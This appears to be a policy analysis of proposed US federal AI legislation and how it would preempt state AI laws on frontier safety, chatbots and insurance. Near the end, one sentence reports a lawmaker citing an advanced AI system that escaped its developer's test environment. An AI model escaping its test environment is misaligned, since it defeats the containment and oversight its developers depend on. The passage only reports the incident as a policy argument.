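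Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This test could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. A reviewer who multiplied the chance by the damage would get an expected loss of $5 billion, which is less than the benefits, and pass the model. The bill doesn't require more caution than that, though the Under Secretary of Commerce might do so in the detailed rules.

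The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The governors' reported principles did not include this power, which gives the reviews some force. The developer would still choose and pay its own reviewer, but only from a list of licensed organisations that had shown their independence from the industry.

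Another weakness of the bill is that the Under Secretary could raise its coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and only Congress could then bring it under the law.

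The White House would replace state laws with much less regulation. Its framework includes federal duties to protect minors and a request that national security agencies understand frontier models, but no audits or mandatory incident reports. The White House also advises Congress not to create a "new federal rulemaking body". The sponsors could argue that an official in an existing department isn't a new body. The White House might not be persuaded, since, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

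### The months before federal duties begin

State attorneys general asked Congress in September to leave existing state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act would displace some of those laws before most of the duties it imposes take effect, because its preemption section has no delayed start.

If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the ban on state rules would apply at once, but the largest companies would have until 31 December 2027 to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. The licensed reviews would take longer, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a reviewer. If the department issued that licence on the last of the 180 days, companies would have until late June 2028 to hire a reviewer, and the first review might not arrive until the end of that year.

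Some federal law would apply in the meantime. Developers would have to publish reports on new models from the start, and the Secretary could issue emergency orders. Incident reporting would wait until the department set up a confidential system, which it would have 180 days to do. A developer that had already published a safety plan under California law might well leave it online, but California could no longer penalise the developer for ignoring it.

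The sponsors have a reasonable case for some delay in the federal duties, since officials need time to write rules and companies need time to follow them. But that isn't a reason to start preemption first. Congress could let each state duty lapse on the day its federal counterpart begins. This would add little burden for the companies, because most of them already comply with the state laws.

The June draft raises a similar problem. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives no start date for most of the federal duties. If those duties took a year to begin, they would be missing for a third of the three-year preemption period. States could at least act again once that period ended, adding to whatever federal duties then existed.

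### Who decides what counts as development

Neither the governors nor the White House defines "development", and it isn't among the terms that Trahan's office lists as defined in the June draft. None of the texts gives an agency the job of deciding whether a particular state law is preempted. A company would usually raise that question in court, by suing to block the law or by arguing in its own defence that Congress had preempted it.

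Many rules could count as regulating either use or development. A state ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm looks like a rule on use if a company can comply by adding a filter, but like a rule on development if it has to retrain the model. The word "specifically" in the June draft helps the state, because the ban covers what chatbots tell people and doesn't mention training. A judge might still look at the law's practical effect.

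The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this argument by naming its three subjects, but its wording creates new disputes. Under the bill's definition, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for others to use. States may regulate deployment by deployers, but that exemption doesn't cover duties on developers concerning a model's "release". OpenAI is both developer and deployer when it offers its own model to the public, and it is hard to see how deploying the model differs from releasing it.

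This matters only for laws on the three subjects, since the bill doesn't displace any others. But one of those subjects, incident reporting, is broad. It includes any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and one of the examples, the "material failure of a safety mitigation", doesn't have to threaten a catastrophe. Colorado's new law requires chatbot operators to report every year on how their safeguards for suicidal users work. A company that built its own chatbot could argue that Congress had displaced this duty for adult users. Colorado could reply that annual figures aren't incident reports. It would probably have the better argument, but the answer would be uncertain until a court decided.

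A company can delay a state law by challenging it in court, even with a weak argument. Colorado couldn't penalise anyone under its 2024 AI Act while xAI's challenge was pending, and a new preemption statute would give companies another ground for challenging state AI laws.

### A floor for some companies and a ceiling for all

The governors want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, but both House texts would limit what states can require. The June draft does this for AI development as a whole, and the FRONTIER Act does it for its three subjects. If the Commerce Department accepted a model based on the simple multiplication above, California could not require a stricter audit.

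The FRONTIER Act would impose federal duties only above 10^26 operations, but its ban on state rules would protect anyone who builds an AI model, including smaller developers. A company that trained a biology model with half that computing power would owe the federal government no safety report, and no state could require one about catastrophic risks. This gap matters because a small biology model could be more dangerous than a much larger general one.

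The ceiling is harder to locate because the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and "new" could mean two things. If it means duties beyond the federal ones, California could keep enforcing any duty that matched federal law. If it means duties created after the bill became law, California could keep its whole frontier law. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' intentions, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at the existing frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. But some judges give little weight to a sponsor's summary when interpreting the text Congress passed.

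The bill would also forbid states to ask for a safety report but might leave them free to take the much harsher step of banning a model, which would be a strange result. A state law that prohibited the release of a dangerous model would require no disclosure, audit or incident report, so it would arguably fall outside all three subjects. The developer would then have to argue that the state law conflicted with the Secretary's power to suspend models, and courts might agree.

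States would help enforce the federal rules. Their attorneys general could request incident and audit reports, and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's lawsuit on hold. This largely meets the governors' condition that states be able to enforce national standards. But the bill would also protect licensed reviewers from almost all lawsuits over disasters, including those under state law. A family whose relative died because a reviewer was careless could not recover damages from that reviewer without proving wilful misconduct. The governors count tort law among the states' traditional responsibilities, and this protection would displace part of it, even though it is not in the bill's preemption section.

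### Three state laws under each text

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main targets of the House bills. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety plans, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The June draft used California's 15 days and its $500 million revenue threshold, while the FRONTIER Act uses New York's 72 hours. The sponsors have kept much of what these states require, but their bills would stop the states from requiring more.

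A second California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Operators must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. A third law, SB 1120, bars health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary and requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make that decision.

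| State law | November principles | White House framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 on frontier safety | Probably stays | Displaced | Displaced for three years | Mostly displaced, but the exact extent is uncertain |
| SB 243 on chatbots and minors | Stays | Uncertain | Probably stays | Stays |
| SB 1120 on health insurance | Stays | Probably stays | Probably stays | Stays |

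SB 53 would probably stay under the governors' approach, because their Principles of Federalism protect such laws. The White House framework would preempt it without creating a comparable federal duty. The FRONTIER Act would displace SB 53's requirements for safety plans and incident reports, unless a court read "new" generously. SB 53's protection for employees would probably survive, since it isn't one of the three subjects. That matters because the sponsors left the June draft's federal whistleblower protection out of the July bill.

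The chatbot law is safest under the FRONTIER Act, which expressly lets states protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI. Unlike the exemption for use and deployment, the exemption for minors has no condition about burdens on developers, so a state could probably mandate a protection that required retraining. The summary of the June draft lists no such exemption, so under that draft the law would have to qualify as a rule on use.

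The White House framework describes the child-protection laws it would preserve in two different ways. Its section on child safety would preserve "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. SB 243 isn't generally applicable, because it applies only to chatbots. The section on preemption, however, would also preserve "particular laws to protect children", which might include SB 243. Congress would have to choose between the two descriptions before anyone could advise a chatbot company on whether SB 243 would still apply.

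SB 1120 regulates the use of AI, and an insurer would struggle to show that it burdens something that would be lawful without AI, because California already required a qualified professional to make such denials before insurers had AI to do it. State insurance law also has unusual protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which lets a federal statute override it only if the statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance". Congress can make an exception, but a general AI law that didn't mention insurance would probably leave SB 1120 in place.

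Colorado's requirement that insurers check whether their algorithms discriminate unfairly is more vulnerable to preemption. Under the June draft, an insurer that built its own model could argue that this testing is part of development. That argument would fail under the FRONTIER Act, because discrimination in insurance isn't a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

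Ten days after the June draft's release, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, objected to the draft's central bargain, saying the federal framework "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards", according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026). His objection would hold even if the federal duties were good, since a state might want to go further.

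Workers would have gained a little from the draft. When AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer would have had to disclose this in its 60 days' notice and estimate the share of job losses due to AI. The sponsors proposed only a study of a programme to help displaced workers. These measures fall far short of the say in AI deployment that Moore wants workers to have, and the FRONTIER Act contains no such provisions. Both bills would leave most state laws on how employers use AI in place, so a union could still seek that say from a state legislature.

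Trahan had faced considerable pushback over preemption even before the draft came out, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Her first answer, in an article with Obernolte quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), was that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". This is a fair reason for a Democrat to accept some preemption, since Republicans were unlikely to support new duties on developers without it. But it doesn't show that three years, or a ban covering all of development, was the right concession.

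The sponsors also argued that states would keep the powers that matter most to families. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, said the draft would set a clear national standard for development while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". The July bill made that promise much firmer by adding the exemption for minors.

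Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both bills, presented the narrowing as proof that the sponsors had listened. He said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that he had supported the first draft to develop a better one, and he credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it. The change was substantial, but critics who had objected to three years of preemption now faced a permanent ban on a shorter list of state rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. Her example is a strong argument for federal incident reporting, but it is no reason to stop California from requiring it too.

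Trahan's November revision would let state laws stand if they are more protective, which puts it closer to the critics' position than either bill. National law would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, as the governors want. Obernolte and the Republicans would then have to decide whether a national law is still worth having if California can add to it.
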